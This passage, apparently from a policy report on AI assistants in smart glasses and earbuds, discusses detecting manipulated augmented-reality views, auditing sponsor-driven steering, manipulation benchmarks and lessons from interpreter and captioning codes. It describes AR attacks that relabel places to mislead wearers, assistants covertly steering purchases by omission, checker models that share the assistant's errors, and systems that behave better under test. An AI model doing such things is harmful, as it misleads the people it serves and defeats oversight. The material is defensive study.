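If normal distances follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of unaltered objects would also score above 2. With ten objects in view, roughly one frame in five would raise a false alert. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reduces these false alerts by following each object over time and comparing new descriptions with earlier ones that raised no alarm. The system classified attacks with 80.1% accuracy on 160 attack videos, and 83.0% where something had been removed. For changed text, accuracy rose from about 55% with three clean reference frames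 to 80% with eleven. A traveller entering an unfamiliar station has no such frames unless the device also keeps the raw camera view.

The score measures changes in a model's description, which may differ from what the wearer understands. Software that compares descriptions scores "platform 7" and "platform 8" as nearly the same, but the difference matters to someone catching a train. The researchers acknowledge that single-character changes are hard to detect.

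### Why most alerts would be false

Misleading items are probably rare among the items an assistant shows, so even a good checker would raise far more false alerts than true ones. In an invented example, a wearer sees 500 items a day, of which one in 1,000 is misleading, and the checker detects 90% of misleading items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The wearer would get about 25 false alerts a day and one true alert about every two days.

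- True alerts: 500 × 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.45 a day, or about one every two days
- False alerts: 500 × 0.999 × 0.05 = about 25 a day

Only one alert in 57 would be true, and most wearers would soon ignore all the alerts. For half the alerts to be true, the checker could flag only about one in 1,100 harmless items.

The detector of altered signs would do worse if its test results carried over to the same imaginary day:

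| Checker | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rates | 0.45 | 25 | 1 in 57 |
| Sign detector, standard instructions | 0.45 | 57 | 1 in 128 |
| Sign detector, user described as easily fooled | 0.47 | 296 | 1 in 627 |

Everyday use might produce fewer false alerts than this, because Xiu and Gorlatova designed many of the harmless videos to resemble attacks.

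If the system acted without alerting the wearer, as ViDDAR does when it fades an object, each false alarm would weaken or hide something useful. Checking fewer items would be better. If the checker examined only the 20 items a day that concerned purchases or safety, and one in 50 of those was misleading, it would raise about one false alert a day and one true alert every three days.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

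Requiring a second checker to agree would reduce false alerts, but the size of the reduction depends on how often both checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose the second checker also flagged 5% of harmless items. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's, the 25 false alerts a day would fall to about one. If it repeated half of the first checker's mistakes, 12 or 13 would remain.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If the provider checks its assistant with another version of the same model, both may misread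 a medicine leaflet in the same way.

A very different model can also be a weaker one. When Xiu and Gorlatova replaced GPT-4o with a small open model, accuracy fell to 54.65%, only slightly higher than the accuracy of labeling every video an attack.

Simpler tools can provide independence with less computation. In the same study, software that only compared the words in the two views correctly judged 89.66% of the videos testing for hidden text, compared with 86.21% for the full system, and took about a second. However, this software was poor at most other tasks. A call log or a railway timetable is even more independent.

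### Seconds, metres and words

A checker can examine each item before the wearer receives it, which delays every item, or afterwards, when the wearer may already have acted on it. The table shows how far a person walks at 1.4 metres a second, and how many words an assistant speaks at 150 a minute, during each measured delay.

| Check | Delay | Distance | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViDDAR, blocked object | 0.5 s | 0.7 m | 1 |
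| Altered sign | 7.2 s | 10 m | 18 |
| ViDDAR, misleading object | 9.6 s | 13 m | 24 |
| GPT-5, contradictory items | 19.3 s | 27 m | 48 |

The fastest check is quick enough for someone who is walking, provided the important objects are specified in advance. The others are too slow for live translation or an arrow showing where to turn, but a restaurant recommendation can usually wait seven seconds. The system could hold back advice about purchases until the check is complete, and deliver urgent warnings immediately, correcting them later if necessary. A correction is much less useful if the user has already acted on the mistake, for example by boarding the wrong train.

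### Who runs the checker

The provider has the easiest access to the raw images, the assistant's output and the record of which program produced it, but it could exempt its own paid recommendations from the check. Most research designs don't address this problem. Xiu, Jiang and colleagues, for example, assume that the operating system and the cloud services are trustworthy.

Their detector runs as an ordinary app, so an outside company could in principle supply it. But it receives only the combined view and can't identify which program added an item. To do better, an outside checker would need the raw camera feed, which would let a second company see what the wearer sees. The wearer could choose that company, and the platform could let the checker run on the wearer's phone, but a phone may not be able to run the most accurate models.

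### Checking for what is missing

Models struggle to find omissions even when they have the full record. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a copy with lines removed, and asked them to identify the missing lines. Three of the models also took a reversed version of the test, in which they had to find lines inserted into poems. They did this almost perfectly, but were far worse at finding lines missing from poems. The researchers suspect that this is because a gap gives the model nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the scores considerably, but a checker could only do this if it already knew where the gaps were.

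Those models are now old, but the weakness persisted in a more realistic test. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models compare transcripts of medical consultations with notes about them. They measured how often each checker rated a flawed note below an intact copy, where 0.5 is chance. Eight checker designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the note contained something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

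The check worked better when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

For the station announcement, such a checker would list that the 14:52 is late and that an earlier train accepts the same tickets, then find that the earbuds had played only the first fact. Judging by the medical results, it would still miss most omissions, so a wearer couldn't take the lack of a warning as proof that nothing was missing.

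### Auditing many wearers at once

An audit can use a checker that is too unreliable for individual warnings, because the audit compares how often the checker flags answers in different groups. The auditor keeps samples of what the sensors received, what the wearer asked and what the assistant delivered, then compares the flag rate for answers in which a sponsor had an interest with the rate for similar answers in which none did.

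Suppose the better medical checker worked equally well on shopping advice, and an assistant left out a suitable cheaper product in 10% of ordinary answers and 30% of answers involving a sponsor. The checker would flag about 9% of the ordinary answers and 15% of those involving a sponsor. Around 450 answers of each kind would usually be enough to detect that difference, even though the checker would be wrong about many individual answers.

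The auditor would need the provider's payment records to sort the answers, and a way to stop the provider from discarding embarrassing samples. For example, the device could record at random moments and immediately send the auditor a digital fingerprint of each recording, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The auditor would then know if a recording was missing or changed. Since the provider also writes the device's software, auditors should sometimes wear the glasses alongside an independent camera.

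The samples would contain strangers' faces, private conversations and the insides of people's homes, so an audit could create another collection like the footage that Meta's subcontractor labelled in Kenya. The audit would need few recordings, though. If a million wearers each received 500 items a day and the auditor kept one item in a million, it would collect 500 samples a day. Such a small sample could miss an assistant that steers only a few vulnerable people.

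The device could keep a list of facts, such as the products and prices on a shelf, instead of the recording. This protects bystanders better, but anything the device failed to recognise would be missing from the audit too.

Staged scenes, such as the Dutch authority's simulated resuscitation, avoid most of the privacy problems because everyone present has agreed to take part. The auditor also knows everything in the scene. The scene can be a scale model, like the 90-centimetre-long city that Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) built for *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*. People wearing a pass-through headset steered a toy car through the city. A virtual label made the hospital appear to be a hotel, and two of the three people in a pilot drove there when asked to find the hotel.

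Test accounts can reveal whether an assistant treats wearers differently. An auditor could set up accounts for two fictional wearers who differ only in spending habits, then walk past the same shelf using each account. But a provider might recognise new accounts or a familiar test room and behave better during the test. A small panel of paid volunteers, recording only in agreed places, could show whether the test results hold in ordinary use.

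### What a manipulation test for wearables would add

Researchers now test language models for manipulation in two main ways. One uses simulated people, which makes it easier to compare many models. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 1,000 four-turn conversations, 200 of them about consumer choices. Each model received a hidden objective. A judge scored 15 tactics, including false urgency and invented authority, from 0 to 10 each. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

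GPT-4o played the person in every conversation and also judged the conversations. The simulated person resisted less when the manipulation score was higher, but that may partly be because the same model produced both the person's replies and the scores. People also scored 1,680 of the conversations, which helps check the judge's scores but doesn't show how a real person would have responded.

The other method uses real participants. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the political conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views or actions on policy. Results also varied by country and across politics, finance and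 health. A low count of manipulative phrases is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is safe, and a good result on health advice is weak evidence that it is safe for shopping.

Both tests use text. The book chatbots steered people by leaving out a cheaper product or describing it without enthusiasm, and neither tactic is among Akbulut and colleagues' eight. A test for wearables would need a physical place whose contents the testers know, such as a staged shop. Testers would randomly assign people to an assistant with a sponsor, the same assistant without one, or no assistant, then record what they bought and which suitable products the assistant never mentioned. They would also switch the gaze and pulse sensors on and off to measure whether reading the wearer's reactions makes the steering more effective.

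The tester would have to let a proactive assistant choose when to speak, because it can steer people partly through timing. A staged hazard, such as a trolley rolling slowly across the aisle, would show whether the assistant spoke at the wrong moment. The shopping test could continue for weeks to find out whether people learn to distrust the assistant or stop checking the shelf.

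## What do interpreting, captioning and other access services teach?

Access services show how to write clear duties for someone who relays sights or sounds, and how hard it is to enforce those duties when users can't check the original. Deaf people have long depended on interpreters and captions, and blind people on friends, describers and, more recently, phone apps. Anyone whose glasses or earbuds replace direct sight or hearing is in a similar position.

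### Passing on everything that someone says

American sign-language interpreters began to write down their duties in the 1960s. In 1964 the founders of what is now the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf (RID) decided to draw up a code of ethics, according to Pennise's *Shifting the Balance of Power from the Interpreter to the Deaf Consumer*. An earlier version of the code, in a book from Gallaudet University Press, includes the reminder that interpreters "are not editors".

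The Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf (RID) shares its current code, the *NAD-RID Code of Professional Conduct* (2005), with the National Association of the Deaf (NAD). Interpreters must convey "the content and spirit of what is being communicated" in language their clients readily understand, and they must correct their mistakes promptly. They must not give advice or personal opinions. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and they may not use confidential information from an assignment for their own gain.

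Interpreters in US federal courts have a stricter duty. The Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics* requires them to translate "without altering, omitting, or adding anything to what is stated or written", and without explaining it. They must tell the court if they doubt they can do the job well, and report anyone who tries to make them break the rules. Only the court may pay them for their work there, unless it lets them work for a lawyer in the case when no other interpreter is available.

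Earbuds that followed the court rule would have told the traveller about the earlier train as well as the delay. Even an accurate summary of the announcement would break the rule.

Television captions have a standard of their own. Deaf viewers had long been frustrated by poor captions, according to the NAD, before the US communications regulator, the FCC, announced quality rules in 2014. The current text is in the eCFR's *Closed captioning of televised video programming*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. Captions must give deaf viewers the content of the soundtrack to the same extent that hearing viewers get it. The standard has four parts:

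- Accuracy: captions match the spoken words in order, with correct names and numbers, and identify speakers and sound effects. Captioners may paraphrase only when time is too short.
- Timing: captions appear and disappear with the speech, as nearly as the type of programme allows, and stay up long enough to read.
- Completeness: captions run from the beginning of the programme to the end, as far as possible.
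- Placement: captions don't cover faces, on-screen text or anything else that viewers need in order to follow the programme.

The FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014) calls its caption quality standards "non-quantitative". They set no maximum error rate, and the FCC overlooks minor errors after considering, among other things, whether viewers could still understand the programme. This approach is sensible for a drama, but less so for a station announcement, where one wrong digit could send a passenger to the wrong platform.

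The *Guidelines on Providing TV and On Demand Access Services* from Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, recommend that live subtitles lag by no more than 4.5 seconds on average, or about 11 words at an ordinary speaking pace. Broadcasters may take longer over news and emergency announcements if that makes the subtitles more accurate. Live translation in earbuds involves the same trade-off, and the traveller would probably accept a few more seconds' delay to get the right platform.

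### Weak enforcement

Professional duties depend on enforcement, and the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf (RID) has rarely punished anyone. Pennise, who has held several posts at RID, counts 23 interpreters it sanctioned in 18 years. That is about 0.13 a year for every 1,000 certified members, compared with 3.76 for American doctors. The most common sanction was having to write an essay, and only three interpreters permanently lost their certification.

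Pennise attributes the low complaint rate to short deadlines and a rule that only people directly affected could complain, though it could also mean that interpreters behave well. A more basic problem is that deaf clients often can't tell when an interpreter has left something out. In 2023, RID let anyone file a complaint and began requiring members to report colleagues who break the code. A hearing colleague who knows sign language can notice omissions that the client can't, and an independent auditor could do the same for wearers.

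Caption enforcement also begins largely with complaints. If the FCC sees a pattern of poor captions, it can require a written plan, followed by spot checks and a report on the results. The Desk (2026) reports that in 2026 the FCC adopted an order that will end cable operators' duty to seek caption-quality certificates from programme suppliers. These certificates were never strong evidence of quality, because a supplier can certify captions that nobody has checked.

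### Choosing what to describe

Audio describers can't follow the interpreters' rule, because a picture contains more than they have time to describe. They speak in the pauses of a film or play to tell blind people what is happening. The American Council of the Blind's *Audio Description Standards* (2009) state that describers "leave out far more than we ultimately include". The council suggests a pace of about 160 words a minute and advises describers to start with the general scene, add the details that matter most, and skip what listeners can already hear. When a phone rings, for example, a describer may need to say who answers it but not that it is ringing.

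Describers may leave things out because they are unimportant or because time is short, but not because of their own discomfort or political beliefs. A describer who would be tempted to censor a violent or sexual scene should turn down the job. Ofcom also tells broadcasters not to censor sensitive material unnecessarily or overburden listeners with detail.

This test is based on the reason for an omission, and it suits an assistant better than a requirement to describe everything. An assistant that describes a shelf of eight sandwiches has to be selective, but a sponsor's payment is no more legitimate a reason for leaving something out than a describer's embarrassment. However, a listener who never hears about a scar can't know whether the describer ran out of time or felt squeamish. An auditor would have the same trouble with an assistant unless the provider recorded how the assistant chose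 what to mention.

Describers also have obligations both to the organisation that hires them and to the people who listen, according to a code of conduct in DCMP's *Description Key*. A theatre that pays for description might want its shabby set to sound grander than it looks. A describer's position is closer to a provider's than a court interpreter's is, but the theatre's audience has at least come to see the theatre's own show, whereas a café that pays for a mention is interrupting someone's journey.

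### Limits that a laboratory can measure

The eCFR's *Over-the-counter hearing aid controls* set a sound output limit that requires no interpretation. They cover hearing aids that American adults with mild to moderate hearing loss can buy without seeing a professional. Such an aid may produce at most 111 decibels, or 117 if it automatically reduces amplification as incoming sounds get louder. To check this, a tester attaches the aid to a small cavity that stands in for the ear canal, turns the volume fully up, and plays a 90-decibel tone into the microphone. The aid must stay within the limit at every frequency it uses.

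The FDA, the US medical regulator, first proposed output limits of 115 and 120 decibels for over-the-counter hearing aids, while a group of hearing-care associations wanted 110, according to a comparison by ASHA, an association of speech and hearing professionals. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Medical Devices; Ear, Nose, and Throat Devices; Establishing Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (2022), lowered the proposed limits, which cut the maximum sound pressure by roughly a third.

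Several of the rule's other requirements could be adapted for earbuds that carry an assistant:

| Requirement for hearing aids | Possible version for an assistant |
|---|---|
| Output of at most 111 or 117 decibels | A maximum volume for the assistant's voice |
| Delay of at most 15 milliseconds | A maximum delay for outside sound that the earbuds pass through |
| A frequency range from 250 hertz or lower to 5,000 hertz or higher | A minimum range of outside sound that must reach the wearer |
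| A volume control that the user can adjust | A volume control that no app or employer can override |

The frequency range is the most interesting of these because it specifies sound that a hearing aid must deliver. An aid that dropped all high-pitched sounds would fail, even if it were quiet and comfortable. Testers also have to switch off features that would make an aid's own background noise seem lower than it is. Tests of assistants need a similar precaution against software that behaves better during tests than in ordinary use.

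An earbud could meet all four of these limits and still translate "platform 7" as "platform 8", because none of them concerns meaning. The delay limit also can't apply to translation, because nobody can translate a sentence within 15 milliseconds of hearing its first sound.

### How blind people check AI descriptions

Blind people have years of experience with descriptions they can't check by looking. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports what 26 blind people said about using phone apps that read text and identify objects. Most of these apps used older technology than today's assistants, and only seven participants used one based on a large language model.

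People could often identify objects within reach by touch and sound. One person's app labeled a package as possibly an ice pop, but the cellophane wrapping felt like a supermarket pack of corn on the cob. Another person could partly tell canned beans from canned tomatoes by shaking the can.

Participants used context to correct familiar reading errors, such as a web address ending in "dot corn". Context was less reliable when a mistake was plausible or the truth was surprising. One app turned "10/01" on a work document into a deadline of 1 October, when the date was 10 January. A teacher doubted an app's description of a vending machine in the staff room because staff rooms at other schools hadn't had one. Colleagues then confirmed that it was there.

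People also repeated the photo, tried a second app or asked someone sighted. A second app sometimes left them still unsure, as when two apps disagreed about whether an object was a clock or a hat. One participant knew that an app had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but the alternative app could read only text and the buttons had symbols. Participants mostly asked sighted people only when the matter was important or the moment was convenient.

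All these methods start with something in the app's output, so they can miss what the app leaves out. When an app read out the questions on a form but didn't mention the blank spaces for answers, its output contained no wrong word to check.

### Better descriptions and more trust

Newer models describe pictures much better, which makes their remaining mistakes easier to miss. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used a phone app based on GPT-4o for two weeks and made 551 diary entries. The initial descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 in the team's earlier study of an older model. Satisfaction rose from 2.76 to 4.13 out of 5.

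The app was less reliable when people asked follow-up questions, which they did in 68% of entries. It answered 22.2% of these requests incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. At least one made-up detail, such as a wrong address or a dose of 100 milligrams instead of 200, appeared in 34.6% of answers about text or graphics. Participants still rated the app 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness.

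Most of the older checks don't catch a wrong dose. Context doesn't help because the right and wrong numbers are both plausible, and two tablets of different strengths may feel the same. People nevertheless used the follow-up questions to identify medicines and check for allergens. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) reports preliminary results from the study suggesting that people used the app for riskier tasks, such as inspecting medical records, as their trust grew.

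GPT-4o is now an old model, so current assistants probably make fewer of these mistakes. But all the participants were experienced users, and beginners might be worse at spotting the mistakes that remain. Results from other systems are also mixed. In one test described in Gao and colleagues' survey of smart glasses, 13 blind and low-vision people each tried the LifeInsight system in six everyday scenarios, and 63 of the 78 attempts succeeded.

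Software can make comparing services much easier. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) describes a prototype that asks three models the same question three times each and merges the nine answers. If the models' answers differ on a colour, the merged description might call a chair "red, pink, or magenta". A separate summary lists where the models' answers match, where they conflict and what appears in only one model's answers. In a study, 15 blind and low-vision participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with this approach as with a single description, and 14 of them preferred seeing the variations.

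The list of details that appear in only one model's description is especially useful because it can reveal an omission. If a warning on a medicine box appears in only one description, the listener learns that there may be something to look for. The method fails when all the descriptions contain the same mistake or omit the same warning, which often happens with similar models. It also takes longer to listen to, so it is better suited to reading a medicine box than to crossing a road.

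### What doesn't carry over from human interpreters

A client who doubts a human interpreter can ask for the speaker's exact words. People can question an assistant too, but in the diary study many of the errors were in answers to follow-up questions. An assistant's explanation of its own answer may also be made up. Letting the wearer replay the original sound or hear a sign read word for word would be safer. Someone who doesn't know the language, or can't hear the recording, would still need a second translation.

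A court interpreter also has no sponsor. The interpreters' codes suggest either disclosing outside money or refusing it. Disclosure did little to protect shoppers in the book experiment, so the court's restriction on payment is the better model for translation and description. The rule against profiting from confidential information would also matter, because an assistant that translates a conversation about money problems could otherwise use what was said to choose loan advertisements.

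Interpreters speak because someone else has spoken, so their codes are of little use for a proactive assistant that chooses its own subject. Audio describers are a better guide, because they choose both what to mention and when. Ofcom advises them to protect the main dialogue first, then sounds that matter to the plot, and then other effects, music and background chatter. An assistant could similarly avoid talking over traffic or people who are speaking to the wearer, and wait for a quiet moment. However, a describer can usually watch the programme in advance, while an assistant has to guess when the next pause will come.

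Full rendering also takes time that a wearer may not have. Television partly solves this with introductions that listeners can play before the programme and with extended description, which pauses the picture for more detail. A traveller can't pause what happens in a station, but an assistant could describe the station's layout before the train arrives. It could also give the urgent part of an announcement at once and keep the rest available, as long as it told the traveller there was more.

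The duties therefore depend on which job the assistant is doing. It should follow the interpreters' rule when it translates and the describers' rule when it describes. Neither rule covers recommendations, because interpreters must not give advice. If earbuds translate an announcement and then suggest a café in the same voice, the traveller may think the station recommended it. Using a different voice for anything the assistant adds, or playing a short tone before it, would distinguish the addition from the translation.

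Regulators will soon have to decide how far standards for human operators apply to machines. In a 2026 proposal, the FCC asks about using speech recognition in a relay service that lets deaf people make calls by typing, and about whether the service needs measures of quality. Those measures matter more without a human operator, who has training and can ask a caller to repeat something.

### Safeguards that would harm disabled wearers

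Designers can easily overlook disabled wearers. Alharbi and colleagues cite a review of visual access technologies in which 82% of the studies hadn't involved blind people. In *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?*, Gamage, Do and colleagues (2025) looked at 646 studies and interviewed 24 blind and low-vision people, because there was almost no research on whether the studies matched what people wanted. Needs also vary between disabilities. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) notes that support for low vision, blindness, hearing, memory and mobility differs in the feedback, timing and tolerance for error it requires.

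A ban on altering what people see or hear would be the most damaging mistake, because hearing aids alter sound all day and glasses for people with low vision may enlarge or sharpen the scene. Exempting medical devices would help only some of these people, since many disabled people use ordinary phones, earbuds and glasses, and it would tempt providers to relabel features as accessibility aids. A better rule would permit alterations that the wearer chose, understands and can turn off. The rule for over-the-counter hearing aids already gives users some of this control by requiring that they be able to adjust the device to their own needs.

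Visual provenance marks are useless to a blind wearer. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) found a similar problem when blind people used AI to rewrite product manuals: the new instructions often fell short, partly because they still assumed a sighted reader. The mark needs an audible form, such as a distinctive tone or a second voice. A spoken label before every item would soon become tiresome, so the tone should be short, with the full explanation available on request. Deafblind wearers would need vibration or a braille display instead.

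Warnings should reach the wearer through more than one sense. When American broadcasters show emergency information on screen outside news programs, they must also provide it as speech on a second audio channel. Maps and other graphics proved hard to convert to speech, and the FCC has waived that part of the rule since the 2015 deadline, according to IAEM (2026), an association of emergency managers.

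In April 2026, the regulator proposed changing a part of the rule that FCC (2026) calls unworkable. Broadcasters could show a radar map without describing it if they also displayed equivalent information as text and read the text aloud. PolicyRisk's *FCC Pushes for Audible Emergency Alerts on Non-News TV Shows* reports that the spoken message would follow a warning tone and that listeners would hear it in full at least twice.

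Glasses could work much the same way. A warning about a closed footbridge might consist of a tone, a short spoken sentence and a line of text, with a vibration from the wearer's phone if the glasses have no display. The rule should specify what the wearer needs to know, such as the hazard and its direction, without dictating the form of the warning. The wearer could choose the combination when setting up the device, because hearing and reading the same message at once may distract someone who needs only one.

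Some safeguards rely on wearers checking for themselves, for instance by switching to a view without virtual content. This doesn't help a person who can't see either view. The equivalent for a blind wearer would be a command that reads text exactly as written and a quick way to send the same picture to another company's model or a sighted helper. The platform would have to let rival services use the camera, with the wearer's permission.

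Time limits can also backfire. Text that vanishes after two seconds is no use to slow readers, who Ofcom says include some people with cognitive conditions and some whose first language is sign language. A twelve-second limit on speech would cut off a detailed description of a room that a blind person had asked for. Such limits should apply only to unrequested messages, and wearers should be able to keep text on the display for longer.

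Refusing to read sensitive material can protect one person but disadvantage another. In the diary study, the app declined to identify names or addresses in some participants' correspondence, but read out private details such as salaries to other participants. A blind person should normally get the information a sighted person could read unaided, such as the name on an envelope, and the assistant could offer to play it through an earpiece instead of a loudspeaker.

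The describers' rule about objectivity could exclude useful information if designers applied it too strictly. The American Council of the Blind tells describers to say that a man is clenching his fist, not that he is furious. But Ofcom notes that some autistic people may use audio description to help them identify emotions, and for them the word "furious" might be the useful part. An assistant could say that the man is clenching his fist and seems angry, so that the wearer can tell the observation from the guess.

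Some autistic people also find ordinary background noise painful or overwhelming and want earbuds to remove nearly all of it. A fixed minimum of outside sound would protect many wearers in traffic, but it could make a station unbearable for them. The minimum should therefore be a default that the wearer can lower, and the earbuds should clearly indicate what they are removing. They would still have to convey alarms, but not loudly. A vibration and the words "fire alarm, leave by the exit behind you" would give the wearer more information than the siren does.

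## What rules should the assistant itself follow?

The codes for interpreters and audio describers cover relaying, but an assistant also recommends, warns and interrupts. Five rules would cover most of what it does:

1. It serves the aims the wearer has stated.
2. It discloses paid influence or excludes it.
3. It never adjusts its persuasion to the wearer's live reactions.
4. It tells the wearer when it is withholding something relevant.
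5. It speaks unasked only within limits the wearer has set.

The provider can put these rules into the model's training, its instructions or the software around it. The rules can reduce errors and accidental aims, but because the provider controls all three, they won't restrain a provider that wants to break them unless somebody else can check.

### Aims, payments and reactions

If a traveller asks for help eating less sugar, praising a sponsor's cereal bar would work against that aim. Other requests are less clear, such as when a traveller asks where to eat without mentioning price, distance or food. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, the assistant should assume that people want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, and avoid asking trivial questions. That assumption is reasonable for price and distance, but it could lead the assistant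 to send someone who can't climb stairs to an upstairs café. To speak without being prompted, the assistant needs a standing request to serve, such as "tell me if my train changes".

Excluding paid influence is better than labelling it, since most shoppers in the book experiment chose a sponsored title even when they saw a label. Under this rule, no payment would affect which options the assistant mentions, their order, or how warmly it describes them. The provider could still sell advertisements and keep them separate from the answers. OpenAI promised this kind of separation in January 2026, when it announced tests of advertising to some American users, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). A screen can show the advertisement in its own box, and an earpiece could play it in a different voice or at another time.

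Excluding sponsored advice has a cost, because advertising helps pay for some glasses. Some wearers might prefer cheaper glasses with sponsored advice, but they would be agreeing to an influence they mostly can't detect afterwards.

The rule about live reactions should be narrower, because few wearers would object to an assistant that sees a puzzled face and explains again. The rule should let the assistant use gaze, pulse and expression to judge whether the wearer has understood or is busy, but not to choose which product to favour or how to argue for it. A provider could enforce this by never sending those signals to the part of the system that makes recommendations. The evidence that such signals make persuasion stronger is still thin, so the rule might prevent little harm for now. But it would place little burden on an honest provider, and it is easier to adopt before anyone's income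 depends on using these signals to persuade.

### Permission to perceive and permission to speak

Proactive assistants often have a single setting for both how much they perceive and how much they intervene. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) separates the two.

The researchers began with 14 people who explored a public website of data on fatal uses of force by American police. The participants believed an AI assistant was sending them messages, but a researcher was watching their screens and writing the messages. Participants used 38 of the 70 unrequested messages. Many of the others offered a recognisable kind of help that was badly timed or unwelcome.

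Khan and colleagues then built SpotMe, a browser extension that monitors the user's screen, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. Every 15 seconds, it sends the previous 30 seconds of activity to GPT-5.4, which decides whether to stay silent, ask if the user wants help, or help directly. The user can switch off any input, limit how far SpotMe may intervene, and turn off any of eight kinds of help. The software removes switched-off inputs before sending data to the model and blocks replies that exceed the intervention limit, so neither restriction depends on the model following instructions.

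Sixteen people tried SpotMe on the same website in sessions of about 90 minutes. They first used it with every input on and direct help allowed. Next they read a log of its decisions, including some decisions to stay silent. Finally they tried the controls and chose the settings they would want on their own computer.

| Most that SpotMe may do | All 16 participants | The nine who left every input on |
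|---|---|---|
| Help directly | 7 | 5 |
| Ask first | 4 | 3 |
| Stay silent | 2 | 1 |
| Depends on the situation | 3 | 0 |

Four of the nine people who let SpotMe perceive everything did not want it to help without asking. This shows that some people want to limit what an assistant perceives separately from when it helps, but not how common that preference is. Some of the nine may also have kept the default settings out of habit. The sessions ran on the researcher's computer, so broad perception exposed none of the participants' own files. An assistant in glasses would perceive the wearer's home and other people's conversations. Even in these sessions, one participant wanted SpotMe to ignore personal talk if her husband came into the room.

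People who chose to be asked first mostly wanted to finish their own thoughts, but another participant expected constant asking to become tedious. One person who chose silence still wanted SpotMe to interrupt if she was completely misreading the data. A wearer who silences an assistant would presumably still want to hear about a fire, so silencing it needs exceptions that the wearer agrees to in advance.

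The kind of help mattered too. One participant turned off help with interpreting the data because it felt risky to have an AI "tell me what to think about these patterns". Another worried that suggestions about where to look next would set an agenda, but kept them on. On glasses, letting the assistant announce a new platform shouldn't also allow it to recommend a café.

Permission for unrequested speech could also expire. OpenAI requires assistants that carry out tasks for a user to agree with the user on what they may do, and to stop at a set time unless the user renews the agreement. App developers can't override this requirement. OpenAI wrote it for actions such as booking flights, but it would suit unrequested speech equally well. A traveller could allow spoken directions until arrival and wouldn't have to remember to turn them off.

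The log may be SpotMe's most useful feature for wearers. Before reading it, some participants had mistaken SpotMe's silence for a delay, and all 16 agreed that seeing its decisions to stay silent helped them understand how it worked. Five disagreed with one of its decisions or with part of the reason it gave. On glasses, a similar log could show that the assistant had noticed the cheaper water and not mentioned it, which is close to what the rule on withholding requires. But SpotMe logs only some of its silences, and the reasons it gives are written for the user rather than a record of how the model reached its decision. A provider with a sponsor could leave the water out of the log or have the model write "not relevant" beside it.

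### Showing what was removed

*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) sets out a design framework with three principles for AI assistants in augmented and virtual reality. Transparency means people can see what the system is doing and why. Adaptivity means the system's help changes as they learn. Negotiability means they can refuse, question or reverse what it does.

Under these principles, a headset that paints over advertisements must tell the wearer that it is hiding something and why. The wearer must be able to change what it hides and see the original with a command such as "show me what was removed". Highlights that help someone notice things should fade as the person learns to notice them unaided.

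The command is easy to provide on a pass-through headset for anything still in front of the camera. It is harder to provide on sealed earbuds, which would have to store sound they would otherwise discard, including the voices of people nearby.

Disclosure can also defeat the purpose of a filter. A wearer who hides advertisements to concentrate doesn't want a message about each one. A small permanent sign that the filter is on, with a list of what it has hidden available on request, would usually be enough. But if the assistant misidentified something it hid, the list would repeat the mistake, and only the original image would reveal it.

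Piumsomboon presents the three principles as defences against three forms of manipulation that philosophers describe. Transparency counters trickery, negotiability counters pressure, and adaptivity prevents the system from bypassing a person's judgement by gradually replacing it. The first two defences are weaker than this suggests. Participants in the Vision Pro study chose shirts because of logos they knew were virtual, and the right to reverse a change helps only people who think to use it.

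No experiment has tested the framework as a whole. Piumsomboon calls its eight main propositions hypotheses, "not validated findings", and illustrates them with two invented students. However, in one of the studies behind the framework, a prototype that hid billboards helped people feel calmer and more focused, but raised concerns about hiding relevant information. In another, on construction work, giving people less control over AR assistance reduced their workload but also their sense of autonomy.

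The framework includes tests that a provider could run. One checks whether people can find and use the controls for undoing a change and seeing the view without nudges. Another compares people who receive nudges with people who don't. The assistant fails this test if the nudged group can't explain its choices in terms of its own goals, even if that group gets better results.

### What OpenAI's rules require of a glasses maker

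OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its fixed rules come first, then its adjustable rules, then instructions from developers, then instructions from users. A company that builds glasses on an OpenAI model is a developer, so its instructions outrank the wearer's.

| Subject | OpenAI's rule | Effect on a glasses maker |
|---|---|---|
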